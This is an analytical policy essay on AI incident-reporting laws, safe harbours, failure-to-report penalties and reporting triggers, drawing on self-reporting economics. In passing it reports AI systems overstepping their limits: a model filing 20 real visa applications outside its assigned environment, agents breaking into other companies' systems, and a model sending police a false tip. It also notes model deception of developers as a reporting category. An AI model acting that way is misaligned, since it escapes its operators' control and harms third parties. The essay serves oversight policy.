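# Safe harbours and penalties in AI incident and dangerous-capability reporting laws

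## What reporting laws ask for and why developers hesitate

AI incident reporting laws require companies that develop AI to tell a government when one of their systems causes serious harm or breaks out of the limits they set for it. Some bills would also require a report as soon as a company finds that a model can do something dangerous, even if the model has never done it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. State law defines these as models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual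 revenue.

The state laws penalise developers for failing to report. Several proposals would also reward candid reporting with a safe harbour, a legal rule that spares a party some consequence if it meets stated conditions. The case for a safe harbour starts from the fact that a company's frank account of its own failure is just as useful to anyone who wants to sue or fine the company as it is to the people trying to prevent the next failure.

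### Why governments want reports

An AI system's developer is usually the first to learn of a problem, because it runs the tests, keeps the logs and monitors the model in use, while officials and customers see a finished product. A hospital that runs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) cannot guard against a fault that the agent's developer has found but not disclosed.

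Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, described how sharing this information helps. Other developers can check their own models for the same weakness. Officials can take steps that only a government can, such as having national security experts run further tests on a model that shows new skill in biology or hacking. A company that knows outsiders will read its test results is less able to sacrifice safety for speed. Kolt and colleagues argued that regulators without such information get caught off guard. They pointed to early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the large general models behind today's chatbots.

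Public databases fill little of this gap. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered tangible harms from systems already in use and left out vulnerabilities and close calls. Most of its top contributors come from civil society, Wei and Heim noted, and such databases often lack the detail an engineer needs to learn from a failure. Legal mandates have also revealed little so far. In 2026 AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and the public learned of it from independent researchers, the AI firms' own announcements, the affected companies and government evaluators. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, takes this as a sign of important gaps in the existing rules.

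### Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives a mild example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and, over several months, filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. The filings caused little harm, but the model had acted outside the environment its operator had assigned to it.

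A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For example, if the State Department's site had been offline whenever the model tried to reach it, the model would have made the same attempt and only luck would have stopped it.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not harm has occurred. For example, a model in a laboratory test might guide a novice through the steps for producing a pathogen. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a company that discovered such a capability would announce it, tell the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release.

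Wei and Heim count near misses as a kind of incident, whereas guidance published by three US agencies in October 2026 defines them separately. Separating them helps show who could know about each. An incident often has a victim or a witness; a State Department clerk, for example, might have noticed 20 unusual applications. A near miss or a dangerous capability may leave no trace outside the developer's logs. A law that covers only harm therefore collects many reports of things others could have found and misses much of what only the developer knows.

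### Laws and bills in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The main enacted laws and proposals are as follows.

- China: the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, oblige providers to inform the authorities when they detect illegal content or misuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).
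- European Union: the AI Act of 2024 is in force and contains a duty to report serious incidents.
- California: the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is in force, and on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further safety legislation, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.
- New York: the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has become law.
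- Illinois: the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audit duties following a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
- Utah: HB 286 died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, as told in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026); its sponsor plans to bring it back.
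- US Congress, H.R. 9477: Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in June 2026, and it has not become law.
- US Congress, H.R. 9925: the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, awaits action in the House while Trahan rewrites it.
- US Congress, H.R. 9333: the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a bill for a voluntary reporting programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has not become law.
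- SAFE AI Act: three House members released an outline on 19 November 2026, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and have yet to introduce a bill.
- Anthropic's draft federal bill: the company has shared it privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

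Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of any federal bill that has not passed will have to start again in January 2027, this time under Democratic majorities in both chambers. Much depends on whether a federal law would override state ones. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline of a revised version would let stricter state laws stand, but that she had not released the full text by the end of that month. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

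The executive branch has acted without a statute. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. Within days, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

### What a developer risks by reporting

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor would want much the same information.

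Fines are the most obvious danger. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make large frontier developers comply with the safety framework they publish, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Reporting a failed safeguard could then amount to admitting that the company had broken its own framework. Lawsuits are another danger, and Congress may make them easier to bring. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let parties sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. It also mentions a planned bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards, which would give individual engineers their own reason not to report.

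A developer might also hesitate to report because its model could be suspended, and it might lose far more from a suspension than from any fine. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Incident reports would go to an under secretary in the same department, so a developer reporting a dangerous capability would be giving the facts to the office best placed to have the model shut down. Anthropic's draft bill also sends reports to Commerce but makes a shutdown harder. The department would have to persuade a federal judge, and could seek a shutdown only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

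Kolt and colleagues add some commercial worries. Logs of an incident or a description of a new model may reach competitors. Reporting may also damage a company's reputation, especially if rivals say nothing about similar failures, because the company that reports then looks like the only one with the problem. Disclosure to the authorities does not always earn much goodwill either. After Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them a false tip, the police complained that the company had taken roughly two months to tell them.

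Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. This is probably the most serious objection to mandatory reporting of dangerous capabilities, because a company that deliberately avoids testing for them can truthfully say it has nothing to report.

Kolt and colleagues list these as challenges that developers are likely to face, but they do not measure how much reporting is lost as a result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, holds in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Its members are the companies that would do the reporting, so they know what would discourage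 them, but they also have an interest in avoiding penalties. Companies do sometimes disclose embarrassing facts when the harm is small, as Anthropic did when it reported the visa applications to the government itself. It is unclear whether they would do the same if the harm were large.

### Four kinds of protection

People use "safe harbour" for at least four different bargains, and the cost of each falls on someone different.

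| Protection | What the developer gains | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|
| For the act of reporting | Nobody may punish it merely for having filed a report | Agencies, customers or employers give up the power to retaliate |
| For the report as evidence (evidentiary protection) | Opponents may not demand the report or put it before a court | Plaintiffs and prosecutors give up a well-informed document and must prove the facts another way |
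| From the regulator's sanctions (enforcement leniency) | The regulator waives or reduces its own penalty | The regulator gives up a sanction, and the public some deterrence |
| From victims' lawsuits (civil immunity) | People whom the system harmed cannot sue over the event | Victims give up compensation |

The narrowest protection covers only the act of reporting. The law-firm note *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft scheme for the US Department of Defense that would promise contractors who report in good faith that they will not suffer adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Because of the word "alone", the department could still act against a contractor over the failure itself, and the note warns that the promise may be less than contractors hope for.

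The AI Incident Reporting Act is an example of the second kind. Courts and agencies could not admit a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that filed it. Under the bill's use restriction, governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or to bring an enforcement action, though they could still use it to respond to a danger. The bill would also exempt reports from public-records laws, which would limit what the public can learn. A victim could still bring a claim if she could prove it from information obtained independently of the report. This requirement may matter little to a victim who already knows what happened, but someone who does not know that an AI system caused her loss has no reason to look for independent evidence.

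Leniency takes nothing directly from an injured person, because the regulator is waiving its own penalty, but immunity removes her whole claim. Unless the law compensates her from another source, she bears the loss for a safety benefit that goes mostly to other people.

All four protections make it less risky for a developer to report candidly. A failure-to-report penalty adds to the risk of staying silent, and it is separate from liability for the event. Say an agent breaks into a hospital's network in March, and the developer finds out in April but tells nobody until a newspaper uncovers the story in September. The developer may owe the hospital damages for the break-in and the state a penalty for the months of silence. A prompt report would have avoided the penalty but would not have changed the damages. A near miss injures nobody and may create no liability, but hiding one is still an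 offence under a law that requires developers to report near misses.

The AI Incident Reporting Act combines a penalty with a safe harbour. The Commerce Department could fine a developer for failing to report and could use a report to check whether the developer had met its reporting duty, but liability for the underlying event would have to be proved with other evidence.

### How the idea developed

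The proposal to pair AI reporting with legal protection is only a few years old. Kolt and colleagues discussed it in a short paragraph in 2024, citing, among other sources, a comment that a group of AI policy experts sent to the US government in 2023. Under a voluntary scheme, they suggested, companies would report confidentially and might put down a deposit, which they would get back in stages as they took part in good faith. Under a regulatory one, the law would provide "liability safe harbors", possibly modelled on environmental and financial regulation, and would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

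Kolt and colleagues wrote that the safe harbours would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". They left open the most important question, which is whether this protection covers the harm that a company reports. Read narrowly, it only keeps the report from creating new legal trouble for the company that files it, which is close to evidentiary protection. A broader reading would also excuse the company from liability for the harm itself, with very different consequences for victims.

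In 2025, Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, from aviation and nuclear power to dams and pesticides. They sorted the design choices under seven headings, including who reports to whom, whether the law compels reports, how close to harm an event must come and what the recipient does afterwards. The choice that matters most for safe harbours is whether the system aims to learn from failures or to hold companies accountable for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, because the two aims tend to call for opposite designs. If a voluntary scheme sends reports straight to a regulator, for example, the prospect of a fine will deter companies from reporting. They suggested considering separate systems, perhaps a voluntary one for learning, modelled on those run by the Federal Aviation Administration, and another in which citizens' reports could trigger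 audits.

Separating the body that collects reports from the one that punishes companies is an alternative to a safe harbour as much as an argument for one, because a body with no power to punish has less need to promise leniency. But the example given for separation concerns voluntary reporting. Once the law requires a report, a company can no longer avoid trouble by not reporting, and the case for protection has to rest on the quality and speed of reports as well as their number.

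By 2026 the debate had moved on to near misses. In May the Frontier Model Forum argued that these were better handled through voluntary channels, since broad mandatory triggers could overwhelm officials with minor reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. In September GovAI instead recommended mandatory reporting of near misses, including events during training and internal use, and mandatory independent investigation of the serious ones. By then, California officials had concluded that a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. The Forum is right that a flood of trivial reports would help nobody, but its own sharing scheme did not yet include government, so near misses shared only among its member companies would not reach the officials responsible for monitoring them.

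Alongside the wider duty, GovAI recommended that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. This is a modest proposal and, on the present evidence, a sensible one, because a pilot would let a regulator compare the reports it receives with and without protection before a legislature permanently gives up penalties or victims' claims.

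## When reporting pays: the economics of self-reporting

A developer that discovers an incident can report it and accept the consequences, or say nothing and hope that nobody finds out. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1990s, mostly for polluting factories. Their work helps show when a safe harbour brings in reports that a government would not otherwise get, and when it only reduces what companies pay for accidents they cause. They have also studied the earlier choice of whether to look for problems at all, which matters most for dangerous capabilities.

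### The price of reporting and the price of silence

For a company that cares only about money, the decision turns on five quantities:

- q, the detection probability, is the chance that an unreported event comes to light anyway.
- F is the failure-to-report penalty.
- L is the company's liability for the event if it surfaces unreported.
- M is its liability for the event after a report.
- C is everything else that reporting costs, such as staff time and delayed sales.

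A developer that reports pays C + M for certain. A silent one pays nothing if its luck holds. If the event surfaces, it pays the penalty and the liability together, so on average silence costs q(F + L). Reporting is the cheaper course when

C + M < q(F + L).

Dividing both sides by q and subtracting L gives the penalty that a government would need:

F > (C + M)/q − L.

Suppose an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network and done damage for which its developer would owe $100 million, so L is 100 (all figures are in millions of dollars). Reporting costs the developer 5 in lawyers, engineers' time and postponed sales, and there is a 30% chance that somebody else will trace the break-in. With no protection, a developer that reports still faces the full liability, so M is also 100 and reporting costs 105 in total. Silence costs 30 on average, plus 30% of the fine for not reporting. The developer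 is therefore better off reporting only if the fine exceeds 250.

If the law keeps the report out of court, and the hospital has a 40% chance of proving its case from evidence it gathers independently, M falls to 40 and the fine needed falls to 50.

| Liability after a report | Fine needed if q = 0.1 | Fine needed if q = 0.3 | Fine needed if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no protection) | 950 | 250 | 75 |
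| 40 (with protection) | 350 | 50 | none |

Reducing M by one million lowers the necessary fine by 1/q million, which is more than three million when q is 0.3 and ten million when q is 0.1. Protection is therefore most useful for events that are easy to hide. Better detection is a strong substitute for protection. Doubling q from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the fine needed without protection from 250 million to 75 million, with no concession to the developer.

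These fines are large; California's law, by comparison, caps fines at $1 million per violation. With a fine of that size and q at 0.3, the developer in the example would report only if its liability after reporting fell to about 25. Some companies will obey the law whatever it costs them, so this calculation applies only to the others.

### Protection and deterrence

Whether a rule that cuts a company's liability from 100 to 40 weakens its incentive to prevent harm depends on what the company expected to pay before. If no law punishes silence, the developer in the example keeps quiet and expects to pay 30. If the law offers protection for reporting and a fine of slightly more than 50 for silence, the developer reports, at a total cost of 45. The incident now costs it 50% more, so it has more reason to prevent the next one. The hospital also gains on average, because it can expect 40 instead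 of a 30% chance of recovering 100.

The developer reports in this example largely because of the fine. Without it, the developer would report only if C + M came to less than 30, which means cutting M below 25. Incidents would then cost the developer less than they did when it could hide them. A legislature that offers protection without a penalty can still get reports, but only by weakening deterrence.

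The argument fails when the developer would have reported anyway. Suppose the hospital's security staff have already caught the agent in the act, so q is close to 1. Any fine above 5 is then enough to make an unprotected developer report. Cutting M to 40 brings in no extra report and lowers what the developer pays from 105 to 45. A safe harbour that covers every kind of incident will include many cases like this one. Suppose that, without the safe harbour, some developers would report and pay 105, while the rest would keep quiet and expect to pay 30. If more than one in five would have reported, the average expected payment without the safe harbour is over 45, so the safe harbour makes incidents cheaper for developers on average.

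This is a good reason to restrict generous protection to events that outsiders are unlikely to discover, and to withhold it once a victim, a journalist or an official has started asking questions. The same safe harbour could therefore help in a country with weak detection and do harm in one where most incidents are discovered anyway.

Even where protection works, the hospital bears the difference between 100 and 40. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts policies for harm by AI agents into three kinds: liability, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and no-fault compensation, which pays victims regardless of who was to blame. No-fault compensation could cover the hospital's missing 60 without raising what a developer pays when it reports. A levy on the whole industry might fund it, though careful developers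 would then help pay for careless ones.

### Cheaper enforcement and earlier repair

The general result behind the example comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. If a regulator catches 30% of offenders and fines them 100, it can let companies that confess pay 30 instead. Breaking the rule costs 30 on average either way, so companies take as much care as before but no longer have a reason to hide violations. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that confess. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

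Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested this on 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student chose the probability of an accident and earned more for choosing a higher one. The experimenters audited with 60% probability and fined students $2.50 for any accident they uncovered, so hiding one cost $1.50 on average. In some rounds, students could commit to reporting an accident in exchange for a smaller, certain fine.

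| Fine for a reported accident | Expected accidents | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|
| No option to report | 91.7 | 108.0 |
| $2.35 | 82.9 | 95.8 |
| $1.50 | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| $0.97 | 111.6 | 61.3 |

At $1.50, the amount that leaves a student no better or worse off for reporting, the number of accidents did not change and the number of audits fell by about a quarter. At $0.97, more students reported, but they also took less care, and accidents rose by about a fifth. Students playing for a few dollars are very different from AI companies, and few regulators can audit 60% of cases. But the experiment isolates the mechanism, and the students responded to the size of the discount. Murphy and Stranlund expect the same trade-off where the law makes reporting compulsory.

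The option to report at $1.50 also raised the expected number of fines from 55 to 72, though only 29 of these followed an audit. Processing the extra cases could use up part of what the regulator saves on investigations, unless cases in which the company has confessed are much cheaper to handle. They may well be, since a company that has admitted the facts has less to contest.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument is about enforcement costs, but a government worried about AI would probably care more about stopping the damage. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added that concern to the analysis. A polluter that reports always cleans up, while one that keeps quiet cleans up only if it is caught. Innes also observed that a government can threaten silent firms with stiffer penalties at no cost to itself, because in a scheme that works, every firm reports and nobody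 pays those penalties.

A developer can patch its own model in secret, so some early repair would happen without a report. But it cannot change the hospital's stolen passwords or warn a rival whose model has the same weakness without revealing the incident. If the hospital's losses grew by 10 a month, a report in April instead of a newspaper story in September would save it 50. That gain is separate from any effect on how much care developers take. It could justify a fairly generous safe harbour for incidents where the damage is continuing, but it gives much less support to protecting reports of damage that is already complete.

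According to *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021), Innes later added that firms spend less on avoiding detection when they can self-report. An AI developer might avoid detection by keeping fewer logs or discussing failures only by telephone, which would make it harder for its own engineers to learn from those failures.

### Whether to look at all

The discussion so far assumes that the developer knows what happened. But a developer usually learns that a model has a dangerous capability by testing for it, and it can decline to run the test.

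*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) studies companies that can pay to learn how risky their activities are. It finds that strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, gives the company the right incentive to find out. Because the company bears the whole loss, information that prevents the loss is worth as much to it as to everyone else. But this result assumes that looking for a problem does not make the company more likely to be sued or fined.

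Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, dropped that assumption and used a real case to show why. Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Colorado's health department then used the company's own findings to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about.

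An investigation leaves behind documents and witnesses that make a firm more likely to be caught. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of a firm that has a 30% chance of being caught if it has investigated and 15% if it has not. If the harm is 100, a firm that has investigated must face a fine of about 333 to take the harm fully into account, because 30% of 333 is about 100. A firm that has not investigated faces the same fine but expects to pay only 50, because it is half as likely to be caught. As a result, firms will investigate too little.

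A duty to report widens the gap, because a developer that finds a problem must itself report it to the government. In later work on product risks, Polinsky and Shavell describe a trade-off in which compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have but leads them to gather less of it.

An example shows how this could happen with a dangerous capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can help an attacker break into hospitals. Testing for this capability costs 1 and removing it costs 10. If it isn't removed, it leads to harm of 100, which investigators trace to the developer 30% of the time.

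- If the developer does not test, it expects to pay 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or 6.
- If it tests and removes whatever it finds, it expects to pay 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 3. So it tests.
- Now the law requires a report of any dangerous capability that the developer knows about, and reporting costs 20 in delay and official scrutiny. Testing comes to 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 20), or 7, and the developer stops testing.

The last step assumes that the penalty for hiding a result is high enough to make a developer that tests also report. Raising the penalty further would have no effect, because a developer that doesn't test has no result to hide. The expected harm to the public has risen from zero to 20.

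A duty to test addresses this directly. Suppose an inspector has a 50% chance of asking for the test records and can fine a developer that has none. Skipping the test then costs 6 plus half the fine on average, so any fine above 2 makes testing worthwhile again. The fine can be this small because skipping the test saved the developer only 1. A safe harbour could also make testing worthwhile by bringing the cost of a report below 15, for instance by promising that officials will not delay a model whose developer has already fixed the problem.

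Of the two, the duty to test looks better on the evidence. Murphy and Stranlund ran a second set of rounds in which students had to pay 20 cents to learn whether they had caused an accident. To make checking worthwhile, they had to lower the fine for reported accidents to $0.97, and the expected number of accidents rose to 98.5, from 91.7 under ordinary enforcement. Leniency meant to encourage companies to test will also make them somewhat less careful, a side effect that a duty to test avoids.

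The weakness of a testing requirement is that test quality depends on effort, so a developer can satisfy an inspector with a feeble test that was never likely to find anything. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking a frontier model is still largely up to its developer or to evaluators it has hired. The paper also cites a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which described the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. A rule that only requires a company to run some test would invite the same behaviour.

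Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest ways for a regulator to reward effort it cannot see, such as varying the fine according to how the violation came to light. In their illustration, inspectors find a revealing internal document in 70% of the cases they bring against firms that had investigated, but in only 20% of cases against firms that had not. Charging a low fine when inspectors find such a document and a very high one when they do not makes the two firms' expected fines equal. (The article gives the low fine as one-third of the harm, but the expected fines are equal only if it is one and a third times the harm, with the high fine at eight times the harm.) This reverses ordinary practice, since prosecutors usually treat a memo proving that the company knew as a reason to seek a higher penalty.

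Another of their proposals, "inverse negligence", would add a fine for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had known. Applied to AI, it would penalise a developer for missing a capability that a competent test would have revealed and a cheap patch would have removed. The regulator would need to know roughly what the patch would have cost, which is easier than judging how hard the developer had looked.

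*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyses the same problem in companies whose employees break the law. Under strict liability, a firm that monitors its staff prevents some offences but is more likely to be punished for the rest. Monitoring can therefore cost the firm more than it saves, which Arlen and Kraakman count among the "perverse effects" of strict liability. Punishing only the firms that fail to monitor would remove this problem, but a firm that did monitor would then pay nothing for the harm it still caused, and would expand a dangerous business too far.

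Arlen and Kraakman's solution combines the two. The law sets a high penalty and reduces it for firms that monitor, investigate and report, but even those firms pay an amount equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. By this standard, an M of 40 for a harm of 100 is much too low. A government following Arlen and Kraakman would leave M at 100 or more, so that the reporter never pays less than the harm, and set the penalty for silence above 250. Reducing liability below the harm makes sense mainly where a government cannot set or collect such a penalty.

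Arlen and Kraakman also argue that a company may sincerely promise to investigate every incident, but once an incident has happened, an investigation can only produce evidence against the company. Employees can foresee this and may doubt the promise. If the law penalises a failure to investigate, the company has a reason to keep the promise.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

The fines in the first table assume the company can pay them. A developer with assets of 200 can lose at most 200 by staying silent, however large the fine. With q at 0.3, that is an average loss of at most 60. An unprotected report costs 105, so no penalty on the company will make it report. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls this the judgment-proof problem. Protection would work if it brought M below 55.

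Most large frontier developers could survive a bill of $100 million, but they might not survive the bill for a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where one accident could cause more harm than the whole industry could pay for. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available, which gets money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. A company that faces ruin if it reports, and only a 30% chance of ruin if it does not, will be tempted to stay silent. A fine is a stronger deterrent when a developer has found a dangerous capability or had a near miss and still has assets to lose. This is one of the better arguments for requiring reports before any harm occurs.

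The detection probability, q, is even harder to estimate. A regulator can count only the incidents that surface, so the AI breakouts that became public in 2026 give little idea of q. Developers also base their decisions on their own estimate of q. If a legislature believes q is 0.3 and sets the fine at 260, but developers believe q is 0.1, the developers will stay silent, because at 0.1 the fine would have to exceed 950 to make reporting worthwhile. Whistleblower channels and audits can raise q and also make it easier to estimate.

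The value of q also varies between events. A near miss that left traces only in a developer's logs might have a 2% chance of coming out. It injured nobody, so L and M are both zero, but reporting it still costs 5. Under the formula, the fine would have to exceed 250, which no court is likely to impose for an event that did no harm. Civil immunity would not help, because there is no liability to remove. If a short form and a promise of confidentiality cut the cost of a report to 0.5, the necessary fine would fall to 25. For near misses, then, reducing the cost of reporting is more useful than protecting developers from lawsuits.

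The classic models also assume many small firms, none of which affects the market. Rablen and Samuel instead modelled a few large competitors and let the regulator decide how often to audit them. In their model, self-reporting always left society better off overall because it saved on enforcement, but it did not always make firms more compliant. When an audit cost the same regardless of firm size, self-reporting lowered compliance in concentrated markets and raised it in competitive ones. When the cost grew with firm size, the opposite happened. Frontier AI has few developers, and examining one probably takes a similar team of specialists whatever its sales, so self-reporting may lower compliance there. This is a reason for caution rather than a forecast, because the firms in the model compete over how much of a single product to sell, which is at best a rough description of AI companies.

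One advantage of having few firms is that the regulator will deal with each of them again. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) models repeated dealings and finds that firms audit, repair and disclose more when the regulator promises lighter future enforcement to those that police themselves. The regulator can offer this without affecting the victim's claim. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a study of American industrial facilities, provides some empirical support. Facilities that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution and received less scrutiny from regulators. However, the study found evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean records, not among those with a history of violations.

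Pfaff and Sanchirico warned in 2000 that firms could also confess to small violations to gain goodwill and keep inspectors away from large ones. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined cases under the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy of reducing fines for self-reported violations. The typical case was relatively minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than the cases the agency had found itself. Perhaps the firms had nothing worse to report, but a regulator should still be slow to relax when a developer sends in many reports about small matters.

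The formula treats a company as a single person, but the executives who decide whether to report have interests of their own. An executive who decides in April to say nothing may have a bonus that depends on a launch in May, and may have left for another job by the time the matter becomes public. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers do not directly bear the firm's liability and suggest adding incentives for individuals, such as liability for supervisors or rewards for employees who report wrongdoing.

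Concern for reputation can discourage or encourage reporting, depending on whether reports are made public. Suppose the hospital break-in would cost the developer 50 in lost customers whenever the public hears of it. If the developer's report becomes public, reporting under protection costs 95 instead of 45, and the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from 50 to about 167. If the report stays confidential, the developer risks losing the 50 only by staying silent, so any fine is enough. Confidentiality is worth more to this developer than a large cut in its liability, and it costs the government no money, but it leaves other hospitals unwarned.

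## What must be reported, and when the clock starts

The fines and protections in those calculations matter only if the event meets the law's trigger. The trigger is what must happen, and what the developer must know about it, before the developer has a duty to report. If the trigger isn't met, a developer faces no penalty for not reporting and may get no protection if it reports anyway.

California's SB 53 can have both effects. If the agent in the hospital example did its $100 million of damage without injuring a patient, the developer would probably have no duty to tell the state. If the developer reported the event voluntarily, the public might be able to obtain the report, because the statute (as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) shields reports of a "critical safety incident" from public-records requests, and this event would not be one.

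### Five triggers compared

California's law is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds specific deadlines. The other two texts are bills in the U.S. House of Representatives: the July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the AI Incident Reporting Act as Moran introduced it in June.

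| Law or bill | Event | Harm required | Knowledge that starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of model weights; loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer | Death or bodily injury for weights and loss of control; none for deception, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The developer "discovers" the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
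| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | The same | A "determination" that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
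| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same four as California | None for weights or loss of control; otherwise as in California | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Loss of control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities and near misses | None | The developer "knows, or reasonably believes" | 7 days; sooner for imminent or continuing risk |

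Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. In the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

### Harm as a condition

The harm requirement has more effect than the deadlines on which incidents a government learns about, although the deadlines attract the most comment. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a developer in California must report a loss of control within 15 days if it injures someone, but has no duty to report one that causes no injury.

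Lawmakers chose this result. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that narrowed several categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's bill at that point still covered hacking that had only the potential to cause serious harm. New York's final text also requires death or injury.

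The injury requirement also undermines the 24-hour rule. That rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone. If an agent takes over a hospital's systems but hasn't yet harmed a patient, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn the authorities, unless the agent's behaviour also falls under the deception category. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control, so its 24-hour rule could work as an early warning. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the definition matters much more without the injury requirement.

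### The Hugging Face breach

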